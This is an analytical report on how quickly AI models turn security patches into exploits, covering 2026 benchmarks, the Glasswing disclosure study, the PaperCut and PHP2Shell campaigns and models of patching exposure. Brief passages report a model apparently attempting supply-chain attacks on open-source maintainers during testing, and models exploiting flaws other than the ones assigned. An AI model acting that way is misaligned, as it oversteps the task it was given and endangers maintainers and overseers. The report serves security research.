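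On nonpublic flaws, the average attack score across seven AI systems ranged from 0.19 to 0.60, depending on the software. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model from September 2026, averaged 0.12 over 17 attacks on these flaws. On 209 publicly disclosed flaws, three systems succeeded in 77% to 96% of attacks. This could mean that models do much worse on flaws they haven't seen, but the two tests also differed in difficulty, scoring and models. The five nonpublic cases are also not a random sample, because Heldt and colleagues chose software they knew well.

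Heldt and colleagues also asked models to repair the flaws. In 92 of 524 checks made after a change had stopped the original exploit, another exploit still worked. Some of these changes were unfinished repairs, but the result shows that blocking one exploit doesn't always make the software safe.

### Larger benchmarks and newer models

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of real flaws, with 898 from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Agents received a proof of concept for each flaw but not the patch, so the test measures only their ability to turn a proof of concept into a working exploit. With a two-hour limit and standard protections off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120. When the models repeated their successful tasks with the protections on, the totals fell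 to 45 and 21.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used only 41 flaws, all in V8, but supplied the patches and left the normal protections on. It graded 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Mythos Preview completed the last step on 18 flaws. None of the eight publicly available models completed it on any flaw in the main test, although GPT-5.5 exploited one when it used OpenAI's own coding tool.

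| Test | Flaws | Starting material | Limit per attempt | Attempts counted | Best result in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | 18 | Source code patch | 3 million tokens per stage | Best of three per stage | 8 (44%) |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | 21 | Compiled old and new versions | Not stated | Best of three | 8 (38%) |
| *CyberBinGym* | 100 | Compiled old and new versions | About 1,000 model calls | One | 20 (20%) |
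| Wang and colleagues | 898 | Source code and proof of concept | 2 hours | One | 157 (17%) |
| Lee and Brumley | 41 | Source code patch | 300 rounds of model output and tool use | Best of three | 18 (44%) |

Newer models score much higher. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench. Penligent, a security company that republished OpenAI's launch figures, lists a score of 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Penligent also lists ExploitGym scores of 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

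Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* lists several qualifications to the perfect score. The score combines everything the model achieved in five attempts per flaw, and OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards. OpenAI also warns that Astra may have encountered some of the flaws before. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the assigned flaw and recalled a different known one.

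Because of this concern, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Penligent reports scores of 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. During this test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit. So a test built from known flaws can also measure the ability to find new ones.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, also reports a large improvement, with the average success rate on one test suite rising from 27% to 59%. However, Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved on real systems without planted flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its evaluations as a lower bound because better prompts, more time or different tools might produce stronger results.

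### What a success rate omits

A success rate doesn't show how long the successes took. In Wang and colleagues' test, Mythos Preview's successful attempts averaged 55 minutes, but that average excludes any that would have taken longer than the two-hour limit. With a six-hour limit, it kept producing exploits well after the second hour. The older Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. A success rate measured only at two hours would not show that extra time helps Mythos Preview much more than Opus 4.6.

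Elapsed time also depends on the company running the model. In Lee and Brumley's test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese model GLM 5.1 both needed about 140 rounds on average to reach the patched code, but Gemini took 3.9 hours and GLM took 31 minutes. Lee and Brumley attribute such differences largely to how quickly each provider handles requests, which is why they limited rounds instead of hours. Limiting rounds makes sense for comparing models' skill, but an attacker racing against a patch also has to wait for slow responses.

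Cost figures that cover only successful attempts can understate the cost of an exploit. GPT-5.5's successful attempts on ExploitGym cost an average of $23 each, but the average over all 898 attempts was $34.55. The whole test therefore cost about $31,000, or $259 for each flaw exploited. On CyberBinGym, an attempt by Claude Opus 5 cost about half as much as one by GPT-5.6 ($14.90 against $28.11), but Claude failed more often, so each of its exploits cost about $248, compared with $141 for GPT-5.6.

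Harder targets cost more to exploit. Lee and Brumley's figures imply a cost of about $1,400 for each V8 flaw that Mythos Preview exploited, including the cost of its failed attempts. Google has offered $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws, which gives a rough idea of what human work on them is worth.

The choice of flaws can change which model looks stronger. On *CyberBinGym*, GPT-5.6 exploited 20 tasks and Kimi K3 exploited none, but Kimi scored 0.52 for attacks on Heldt and colleagues' nonpublic flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13. Some flaws may also be impossible to exploit. Counting the six-hour runs, the models in Wang and colleagues' experiments together exploited 239 of the 898 flaws. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of the full set but 66% of the flaws shown to be exploitable by that time.

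Scores on the same benchmark aren't always comparable either. Wang and colleagues scored GPT-5.5 at 13%, but OpenAI's figure was 25.95%, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. A looser scoring rule could explain much of the difference. GPT-5.5 broke into 210 of the test systems, or 23%, but Wang and colleagues rejected 90 of these results because the model had used a flaw other than the assigned one. For a threshold, those 90 may matter as much as the others, since attackers can use any flaw that lets them in.

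### Repeated attempts

If a model has a chance $p$ of exploiting a particular flaw in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For example, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute. If the chance is 30% each time, five attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. (Ten attempts are too few to estimate the chance well. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%, so the result for five attempts could be anywhere from 29% to over 99%.)

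The formula applies to repeated attempts at one task. Applying it to a success rate averaged over many flaws gives too high an answer, because a model may succeed almost every time on some flaws and never on others. Suppose two models each succeed in 40% of attempts on a set of ten flaws. One has a 40% chance on every flaw, so after five attempts per flaw it should exploit about nine. The other always exploits the same four flaws and never the other six, so after five attempts per flaw it has still exploited only four.

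*CyberBinGym* shows the effect in real data. It ran GPT-5.6 three times on 20 tasks. The table compares the results with what the formula would predict if all the tasks were equally hard.

| | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept, measured | 68% | 83% | 90% |
| Proof of concept, predicted | 68% | 90% | 97% |
| Exploit, measured | 12% | 20% | 25% |
| Exploit, predicted | 12% | 22% | 31% |

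Astra's 39.0% score is probably an average over repeated attempts, because a simple count of exploited flaws out of 20 would give a multiple of 5%. If every flaw had a 39% chance of being exploited per attempt, Astra would exploit about 92% of them at least once in five attempts. The real share would be lower if some flaws are harder than others. But much of the drop from 100% to 39% could come from counting attempts differently, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to prior exposure.

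More attempts can't make up for a small set of flaws. Xiao and colleagues ran three of their models 50 times on each of 18 Firefox flaws to see how consistently they could produce proofs of concept. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on only one each. The 900 attempts per model give a good estimate of each model's reliability on those 18 flaws, but much less information about how it would perform on the next Firefox patch.

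The exploit result has the same weakness. Eight successes out of 18 is 44%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 69%, and only testing more flaws would narrow it. The interval also assumes that the flaws were a random sample of similar ones, which they weren't, since all came from one component and two releases.

### Human time and model time

AISI measures progress with a time horizon. It assigns each task the time that a human expert would need, then uses a model's results to estimate the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes, so it would succeed at 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble those in AISI's tests. The time horizon does not measure how long the model itself takes, which might be two minutes or two hours.

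In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI couldn't tell whether this was the start of a faster trend.

The exact horizons of these models are uncertain because the tests had become too easy. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The horizons are also uncertain because AISI had timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest.

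A horizon indicates how difficult a task a model can handle without help, but one model with an eight-hour horizon might finish such tasks in 20 minutes while another takes 20 hours. Human time can't be converted to model time at a fixed rate because, as AISI notes, models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard. A threshold that depends on the patch gap therefore requires measuring the total time elapsed when a model does the work, including any time people spend preparing it or checking the result.

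### Reporting a distribution of times

A survival curve can show both how fast a model works and how often it fails. Flaws that the model never solved stay in the data as censored observations. The published times for Mythos Preview on the 18 Firefox flaws give these points:

| Time after receiving the patch | Flaws without a proof of concept | Flaws without an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 17 (94%) | 18 (100%) |
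| 40 minutes | 5 (28%) | 18 (100%) |
| 1 hour | 5 (28%) | 17 (94%) |
| 3 hours | 4 (22%) | Not stated |
| 12 hours | 4 (22%) | 10 (56%) |

The median time to a proof of concept is between 12 and 40 minutes. The median time to an exploit is unknown because more than half the flaws had no exploit when the attempts ended. The total needs to include all 18 flaws, because leaving out the four without a proof of concept would raise the share exploited from 44% to 57%.

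The shares in the table count every unsolved flaw as still unsolved at 12 hours, although the model may have stopped working on it much earlier. Attempts ended when the model reported that it had finished or ran out of tokens. Applying the Kaplan–Meier method to hours could therefore greatly overstate the model's ability. Suppose the attempts on all ten unexploited flaws ended after two hours, and seven of the eight exploits came later. The method would drop the ten flaws at two hours, and the estimated share of flaws still unexploited would reach zero at 12 hours, as if the model could exploit everything. The method assumes that censored cases, here the flaws the model stopped working on, resemble the rest. That assumption fails because the flaws that use up a model's budget are usually harder.

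Plotting the curve against tokens instead of hours would avoid much of this problem, since every attempt that used its full budget would be censored at the same point. Researchers could publish the hours and cost of each attempt alongside the curve.

Researchers running timed experiments would also need to record why each attempt ended. Opus 4.7 often stopped early on ExploitGym after concluding that a flaw couldn't be exploited, and its attempts averaged only 14 minutes of the two hours allowed. Raising the time limit would make little difference to a model that stops early, but could reveal many more exploits from one that is still working when time runs out.

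## AI in real attacks and real patching in 2026

In August 2026 an attacker using AI agents built a working exploit from scratch for a newly disclosed flaw in about four hours, and broke into hundreds of organisations within two days. But no dataset yet shows that AI has changed the typical time to exploit. In the best measurement from outside the laboratory, vendors with early access to Mythos Preview disclosed far more flaws and fixed reported ones as quickly as before, while the number that attackers exploited stayed about the same.

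### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own and open-source software. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. IBM joined in May. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that it did not name, and to about 150 more in June.

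In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London compared the 13 named organisations with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic has barred Chinese firms from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join the project later. They had access to Chinese models, which scored much lower on exploit-building tests. The comparison therefore estimates what Mythos Preview added to the tools firms could already get, rather than the effect of AI as a whole.

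Before the launch, the 13 organisations disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month each. Their disclosures then rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 more flaws a month each. High-impact flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times the earlier number. Flaws that vendors credited to their own teams rose from about 4 a month to 32. The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests these were new discoveries rather than old reports released all at once.

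The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Against 26 large non-Chinese firms, and only up to May, the increase was about 40% and statistically weak. Mosk also ran a version that allows for Claude Opus 4.6, a public model that Anthropic released in February and that Chinese firms couldn't use either. The increase credited to Mythos Preview then drops from about 120% to 63%. (Some partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, so this version may credit Opus 4.6 with too much.)

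This many new flaws could have overwhelmed the people who fix them. To test this, Mosk used the Zero Day Initiative's records of flaws that outside researchers had reported. The 13 organisations did not become slower than before at fixing these flaws, relative to other vendors, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions also released fixes for the 13 organisations' flaws about as quickly as before.

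A growing pile of unfixed flaws would not show up in the vendor test, since these records cover only fixed ones. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. The 120% estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 organisations, and at that rate 10,000 flaws would take almost two years to publish. The actual numbers rose faster over the summer, from about 340 a month before the launch to about 1,900 between June and September. (The 120% estimate gives small vendors as much weight as large ones, and Microsoft and Google account for most of the rise.)

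Owners then have to install these patches. Microsoft's disclosed flaws rose from about 100 a month to 592, and those of Oracle, which was not a launch partner, rose from 28 to 719. Mosk did not observe whether or when users installed the fixes, and the Verizon and Qualys data end in October 2025, before the increase. If patching slows as the workload grows, as the 2025 figures suggest, faster discovery could leave machines exposed to more known flaws at once.

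### Why the exploited share fell

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the 13 organisations' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. More disclosures would lower the share even if attackers exploited as many flaws as before, so the drop is not necessarily a success against attackers. Suppose attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws, or 1.4%. If disclosures rise by 120% to 2,200 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to 0.64%. This would account for more than four fifths of the measured drop.

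The way vendors find flaws adds to the effect. They learn about many zero-days because someone detects an attack, whereas a model that scans code mostly finds flaws that nobody is exploiting. Adding thousands of these unexploited flaws to the total almost automatically lowers the share of zero-days.

Mosk addresses this by counting exploited flaws as well as measuring their share. The 13 organisations disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch, with no significant change relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms. Mosk concludes that the share fell because the organisations disclosed more flaws in total. The study offers no evidence that vendors fixed flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited, though Mosk notes that any such effect would take time to appear, because attackers had largely developed that summer's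 zero-days before April.

A standard scoring system that predicts exploitation rated the added flaws about as dangerous as earlier ones. The number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. The number of recorded attacks didn't grow despite the larger supply of exploits, as one would expect if attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding targets.

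These counts are imprecise. Mosk says they rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change. That is true of the total within three months, but the n-day count doesn't rule out a doubling, because its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 78% to almost a tripling. The comparison also covers only flaws disclosed by the end of May, less than two months after the launch.

The comparison with Chinese firms is no stronger here, because only eight of their flaws had evidence of exploitation within three months, against 59 for the 13 organisations. Attacks on Chinese products, many of which are home routers, typically become known about six months after the flaw is published, so a one-month window misses most of them.

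The study has almost no data on the timing of attacks. Among the 13 organisations' flaws from the launch period, only five had a first known attack in the 90 days after disclosure. With five observations, even the range from fastest to slowest has only a 94% chance of containing the true median, and Mosk does not estimate it. Attackers also had no access to Mythos Preview during the study, so the results can't show what they would do with it.

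### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut is software that organisations use to manage and charge for printing. On 27 August 2026 its maker warned that attackers were already exploiting it, according to Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026), and it assigned CVE identifiers to two flaws the next day. An apparently separate attacker started work on 31 August. GreyNoise, a company that studies attackers through a network of sensors, had been tracking this attacker's server since July and published an hour-by-hour account:

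| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its advisory |
| 31 August, 14:45 | The attacker creates a workspace and downloads the versions from before and after the patch |
| 31 August, 16:10 | A scan lists 462 systems that may be vulnerable |
| 31 August, 18:40 | First break-in at a real organisation, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that organisation's network |
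| 1 September, 08:30 | The main campaign starts, with 11 organisations breached in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 1 September, 23:12 | More than 223 systems breached |
| 2 September, 15:46 | Last recorded break-in, for a total of at least 440 systems |

The 440 systems belonged to 395 identified organisations and some that GreyNoise could not name. The attacker, who was probably a Russian speaker, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex and a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to direct hundreds of AI agents. The attack therefore did not need Mythos Preview or a similar model. Nearly half the systems (204) were in education. Bitsight found that education was among the slowest sectors to patch, but GreyNoise thinks the sector's share of the systems mostly reflects who buys PaperCut.

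Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* supports the main points. Blackpoint's analysts traced an incident to the same server, where the attacker had left a directory open to anyone. The files showed comparisons of patched and unpatched versions, and the earliest dated from 31 August. Both accounts describe one attacker's server, so they are not independent evidence of how common such campaigns are.

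Time-to-exploit statistics would not capture this campaign, because they count only the first attack and someone had exploited PaperCut before the advisory. Yet the campaign breached at least 395 organisations that might have avoided a breach if they had patched over the weekend.

The time AI saved is harder to estimate, because the attacker searched online for existing exploits as well as comparing versions, and nobody has timed a skilled person on the same patch. Building the exploit took about four hours of the roughly five days between the advisory and the main campaign. For most of the remaining time, the attacker had not started work. A model twice as fast would have brought the campaign forward by about two hours.

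### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, which an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency patches for two flaws together known as PHP2Shell. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers had found several PHP bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them and the maintainers left them unfixed. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that a small group of maintainers had known about the problem. In 2026 a security firm called Calif used AI to build working exploits and told the PHP Foundation, which then prepared the patches.

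Details leaked before the release, and CJ Moses of Amazon reported that the company's decoy servers had recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the patch. In the full statement, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *PHP2Shell*, Amazon says it doesn't know how that attacker got the information or whether the attempts it saw would have worked on a real system. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes another set of decoys, which recorded requests from only nine addresses in the first 48 hours. These decoys can't be broken into, so they too show only attempts.

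Depending on what counts as exploitation, the interval from patch to first attack could be anything from minus four days to plus four:

| Event | Time from patch release |
|---|---|
| First attempt on Amazon's decoys | −4 days |
| First suspicious request to OffSeq's decoys | −16 hours |
| Earliest of several proofs of concept that Amazon found on release day | −12 hours |
| Evidence of a successful attack on a researcher's decoy server | +3 days |
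| Researchers find traces of successful attacks on real systems | +4 days |

The last row comes from the company Dream, which found what seemed to be a Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken control of 25 servers, as Tsai notes. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) puts the number at 24 firewalls in four countries. The attacks must have happened before Dream found the traces, so even this interval is an upper limit.

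Mass attacks did not follow. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) describes widespread activity soon after the release. *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Cloudflare saw a sharp rise in attempts, but with limited success. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports the same for late October.

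One reason is that the flaws were hard to exploit reliably. Adrian Sanabria, who follows such incidents closely, found that none of the public exploits seemed to work, though Calif and another firm had private ones that did. Tsai relays an explanation that the attack could work on a dedicated test machine but usually failed on a busy server, where other visitors' requests interfered. Testing such an exploit only on a dedicated machine would overstate its danger.

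Fast patching probably helped too. DreamHost, which hosts websites for its customers, had updated its entire network by the day after the release, and many sites went offline until they were patched. A hosting company can patch thousands of sites at once by installing one update for all its customers. But Arghire reports that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. OffSeq lists official fixes for only the four newest release lines, although the flaws also affect much older ones, so some servers will probably stay unpatched for a long time.

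In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the industry overreacted. The low number of victims doesn't show whether it did, because either quick patching or unreliable exploits would have kept the number low. Sanabria thinks the alarm may have helped get people to patch, and expects someone to reproduce the private exploits eventually.

AI's clearest effect in this case came before any attack, when it turned bugs that maintainers had considered harmless into an emergency and so determined when the patch was released. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects many more similar disclosures as people use AI to audit the same widely shared code.

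### From patch or rumour to exploit

In November 2026 Google reported finding an AI tool designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits from them (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). Xiao and colleagues had timed the same task in the laboratory five months earlier. The discovery shows that people outside the AI companies are trying to automate this task. But the tool's existence is weaker evidence than a recorded attack, because it doesn't show how often the tool works or how many victims it has had.

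Attackers may not need a patch to find the flaw it fixes. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, who said his AI agents found an exploitable flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before the public patch came out. It also quotes the software developer Simon Willison, who argues that such speed is incompatible with how open-source projects keep new flaws secret while they prepare a fix.

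Those projects often tell distributors, hosting companies and other maintainers about a flaw in advance. If a vague description is enough, the patch gap can begin as soon as any one of these people hears it, which is earlier than any public record shows. The PHP attempts of 17 October may be an example, although a leaked exploit would explain them equally well.

Madhavapeddy's account is one expert's experience with one flaw. A fair test would give agents equally vague hints about many flaws, including some that don't exist, and record how often they find the right one and how long it takes. It would also run agents without hints, since they might find the same flaws anyway by searching the whole codebase.

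### Has AI shortened the interval?

These cases show that AI-assisted attackers can exploit a flaw within days or hours of starting work, but not how often this happens. Security companies write about campaigns that succeed quickly, and rarely about attackers whose agents work on a patch for a week and fail. Tens of thousands of flaws were disclosed in 2026, so a handful of fast exploits could occur whether the typical interval changed a lot or not at all.

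Most of the long-run fall in time to exploit also came before capable AI agents. Moses reports that groups linked to China were trying to exploit a flaw called React2Shell within hours of its disclosure in December 2025, but nothing in Amazon's summary suggests that AI was the reason.

On the other hand, some AI use must go unnoticed, which biases the evidence toward undercounting it. Victims usually see the exploit but not the tool that wrote it. Investigators could reconstruct the PaperCut campaign in such detail only because the attacker left files exposed, which a more careful attacker would not do. Similarly, between 3 October and 5 November, agents running criminal campaigns carelessly included their working notes in requests to Amazon's decoys.

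The Glasswing study avoids the selection problem because it counts every disclosed flaw of the firms it covers, exploited or not. But it covers 13 large American organisations in their first months with the model, and it measures what happened when defenders had the stronger tool. PaperCut's maker, a smaller vendor, is not among the 13, so a campaign against its customers would not affect the study's main results. The PaperCut campaign therefore does not contradict the study's finding that the number of attacks stayed flat.

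Researchers could answer the question more directly by comparing how many n-days attackers exploited within a week of disclosure in each quarter of 2025 and 2026. Isolating AI's contribution would still be difficult, because the number of disclosures, the quality of detection and the models available to attackers all changed in the same year.

### What still slows attackers

The attacker had little trouble finding PaperCut targets. Using a commercial service that indexes the internet, they had a first list within 34 minutes of creating the workspace and about 1,000 possible addresses after an hour and 41 minutes. This method only works for software that can be reached from the internet, so it would not have helped with machines inside a private network, such as most of the Windows computers that Xiao and colleagues' exploits would affect.

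The attacker took longer to follow up on break-ins than to carry them out. They gained full control of the network at only 12 of the 395 organisations. That took between 5 and 144 minutes from the first access, and GreyNoise attributes delays of several days to the attacker not acting. It is unclear whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access to others. A Cloudflare filter stopped at least one attempt even though the software behind it seemed to be vulnerable.

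Mosk's results support the same conclusion, though the counts are small, because recorded attacks did not grow along with public exploit code. Attackers seem to lack time or reasons to attack more than they lack exploits.

That could change if agents take over the rest of the work. They could read every advisory and start immediately, instead of leaving four idle days. They could also return to abandoned break-ins, which would then matter more. If attacks take little effort, attackers could also become less willing to hold back. The PaperCut attacker told the agents to avoid 28 countries, but GreyNoise counted 20 of the 440 systems in countries on that list. This supports Murphy and Stone's view that attackers can't reliably control how much damage they do.

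AI can also help attackers who don't use an exploit. Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) reports that in early 2026, one person or a small group used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in five weeks by taking advantage of simple passwords and missing two-factor authentication. Faster patching would not have fixed these weaknesses.

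## Models that combine exploit speed with patching speed

The harm from a fast exploit depends on how many systems are still unpatched when attackers start using it. Let $S(t)$ be the share of systems unpatched $t$ days after the patch comes out, and let $X$ be the day on which attackers have a working exploit in use. Then $S(X)$ is the share of systems exposed at first use. Attackers can keep using the exploit after that, so total exposure per system up to some end date $T$ is the area under the curve from $X$ onwards:

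$$E=\int_X^T S(t)\,dt$$

The result is in days per system. Multiplying it by the number of systems gives a total in machine-days, as in the Follina example. Qualys calls this total "Risk Mass". The end date is necessary because some machines never get the patch, and their exposure would otherwise grow forever.

If an AI model moves the exploit date from $X_0$ to an earlier $X_1$, the uplift is the area between the two dates:

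$$U=\int_{X_1}^{X_0} S(t)\,dt$$

The uplift depends on $X_0$, the date without AI, but not on when the count ends, because the end date drops out. Half of the 52 exploited flaws for which Qualys had full timelines were attacked before disclosure. One of them, in the file compression program WinRAR, was exploited 110 days before. For such a flaw, a model that builds exploits from patches could bring forward attacks only by people who didn't have the original exploit.

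### The same success rate at 12 hours and at 60 days

A curve of the following form roughly describes patching in 2025:

$$S(t)=0.09+0.91\,e^{-0.0447t}$$

It gives 35% of systems unpatched at day 28 and levels off at 9%, as in Qualys's data. The example is only illustrative, because that data counts days from when CISA lists a vulnerability, rather than from when the patch is released.

Suppose two models each exploit 8 of 18 flaws (44%), as Mythos Preview did in the Firefox test, but one needs 12 hours for each exploit and the other 60 days. The fast model's exploits arrive when 98% of systems are unpatched, and the slow model's when 15% are. Over the first year, each exploit from the fast model adds up to 53 days of exposure per system, compared with 29 for the slow one. Almost all of those 29 days come from the 9% of systems that never get the patch.

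The formula fits the early and middle parts of the real curve poorly. It estimates that 76% of systems are unpatched at day 7 and 11% at day 91, but the measured figures are 68% and 21%. Joining the measured points with straight lines gives about 85% unpatched at 12 hours and 28% at 60 days, a smaller difference than the formula gives but still a large one.

### Diminishing returns to speed

On the fitted curve, moving an exploit from day 30 to day 1 adds 16.8 days of exposure per system. Moving it from day 1 to hour 1 adds only 0.9. (The straight-line version gives 16.1 and 0.8, so these results don't depend much on the fit.) Each tenfold increase in speed adds much less than the one before:

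| Exploit date without the speed-up | Exploit date with it | Exposure added per system |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 days | 14.9 days |
| 3 days | 7.2 hours | 2.5 days |
| 7.2 hours | 43 minutes | 0.3 days |

Each hour saved near the release date is worth more to an attacker, because more systems are unpatched then. Returns to faster exploit development still diminish, because little time is left to save. If an exploit is already ready on day 1, making it instantly would add at most one more day, regardless of the patching curve.

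Developing an exploit hours sooner can still matter for systems that update quickly. If half of the unpatched browsers in a group update every 12 hours, 94% are still unpatched after an hour and 25% after a day. An attacker who strikes them all at once would reach almost four times as many with an exploit ready in an hour as with one ready in a day, although the earlier exploit adds an average of only half a day of exposure per browser.

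Once exploits take less than a day, the number of flaws exploited matters more than speed for systems that are slower to patch. Suppose a model exploits one more flaw on day 1 that attackers would otherwise have first used on day 30. This adds as much exposure as cutting the time for 18 other exploits from a day to an hour. If attackers would never otherwise have used the flaw, it adds about 52 days of exposure per system over the first year, as much as speeding up 56 exploits by the same amount. These figures include only exploits that attackers use.

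More flaws can also slow patching, but the calculation leaves this out because it uses the same $S(t)$ for every flaw. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) models patching as a queue in which flaws compete for limited resources. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI that finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Its simulation uses synthetic data, and the paper presents the results as a qualitative check of the model's behaviour rather than as estimates of real risk.

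### Evidence from before AI agents

*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) measured $S(X)$ directly, using records from 8.4 million Windows computers. For 54 flaws in popular programs such as browsers and document readers, it calculated the share of vulnerable computers still unpatched on the date of the earliest known exploit. The median share was 86%, and the range was 11% to 100%. The exploits appeared a median of 19 days after disclosure. The paper treats 86% as a lower bound because exploits probably existed before anyone recorded them.

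For a flaw with both of those median values, an instant exploit would raise the share of systems exposed at first use from 86% to 100% and add between 16 and 19 days of exposure per system. $S(X)$ alone would understate how much speed matters for these programs, because it doesn't measure the extra time, which would be more than two weeks for nearly every computer. The data ends in 2012, and many of these programs now update themselves, so today's figures could be quite different.

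Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, replaced the single exploit date with a second curve, for the share of flaws that have an exploit by each day. They fitted it to a public archive of exploit code:

$$P(t)=0.135\,t^{0.349}e^{-0.00079t}$$

This implies that 14% of flaws have an exploit after one day and 52% after 55 days. Multiplying the share of flaws with an exploit by the share of systems still unpatched gives the average share of systems that attackers could exploit. That share peaks at 41% on day 55 and falls to 8.5% after a year. The calculation covers only flaws disclosed before a patch existed, which were 22% of the flaws in the source data.

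Lohn and Jackson then changed one speed at a time. Writing patches faster made little difference because installing them takes much longer, an assumed 144 days on average. Installing patches faster helped far more, even if exploits appeared instantly. If every flaw had an instant exploit, the exploitable share on day 55 would be about 78% instead of 41%. Some of that increase comes from exploiting flaws that would otherwise never have had an exploit, rather than from speed.

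In their installation curve, every system is eventually patched, and less than 1% of systems remain unpatched after two years. The curve therefore probably understates the exposure from forgotten machines.

Both calculations also treat every day of exposure as equally dangerous. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*, which covers flaws published from 2017 to 2020, suggests that attacks build up slowly. For 17% of exploited flaws, sensors detected an attack on the first day they could recognise one, but less than 0.2% of all detected exploitation happened on that first day.

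A better calculation would therefore weight each day by how heavily attackers use the exploit. If $a(u)$ is the rate of attacks $u$ days after first use, the number that find an unpatched system is proportional to

$$\int_0^{T-X} a(u)\,S(X+u)\,du$$

When attacks build up over months, finishing an exploit in an hour instead of a day starts the build-up 23 hours earlier, and very few systems get patched in that time. But agents could change how quickly attacks build up. The PaperCut attacker breached 78 organisations in the first hour of the main campaign.

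Kenna Security also offers the closest thing to a natural experiment on early exploits. On average, exploitation happened 98 days earlier when exploit code came out before the patch than when the code came out afterwards. Patches and detection signatures didn't arrive any faster in those cases, so Kenna Security concludes that early exploit code helps attackers. But people don't choose which flaws to write exploits for at random, and attackers may already have been more interested in these flaws. The 98-day figure also depends on the length of the study, because the gap between the two groups grows over time. An earlier volume, with less data, reported a difference of 47 days.

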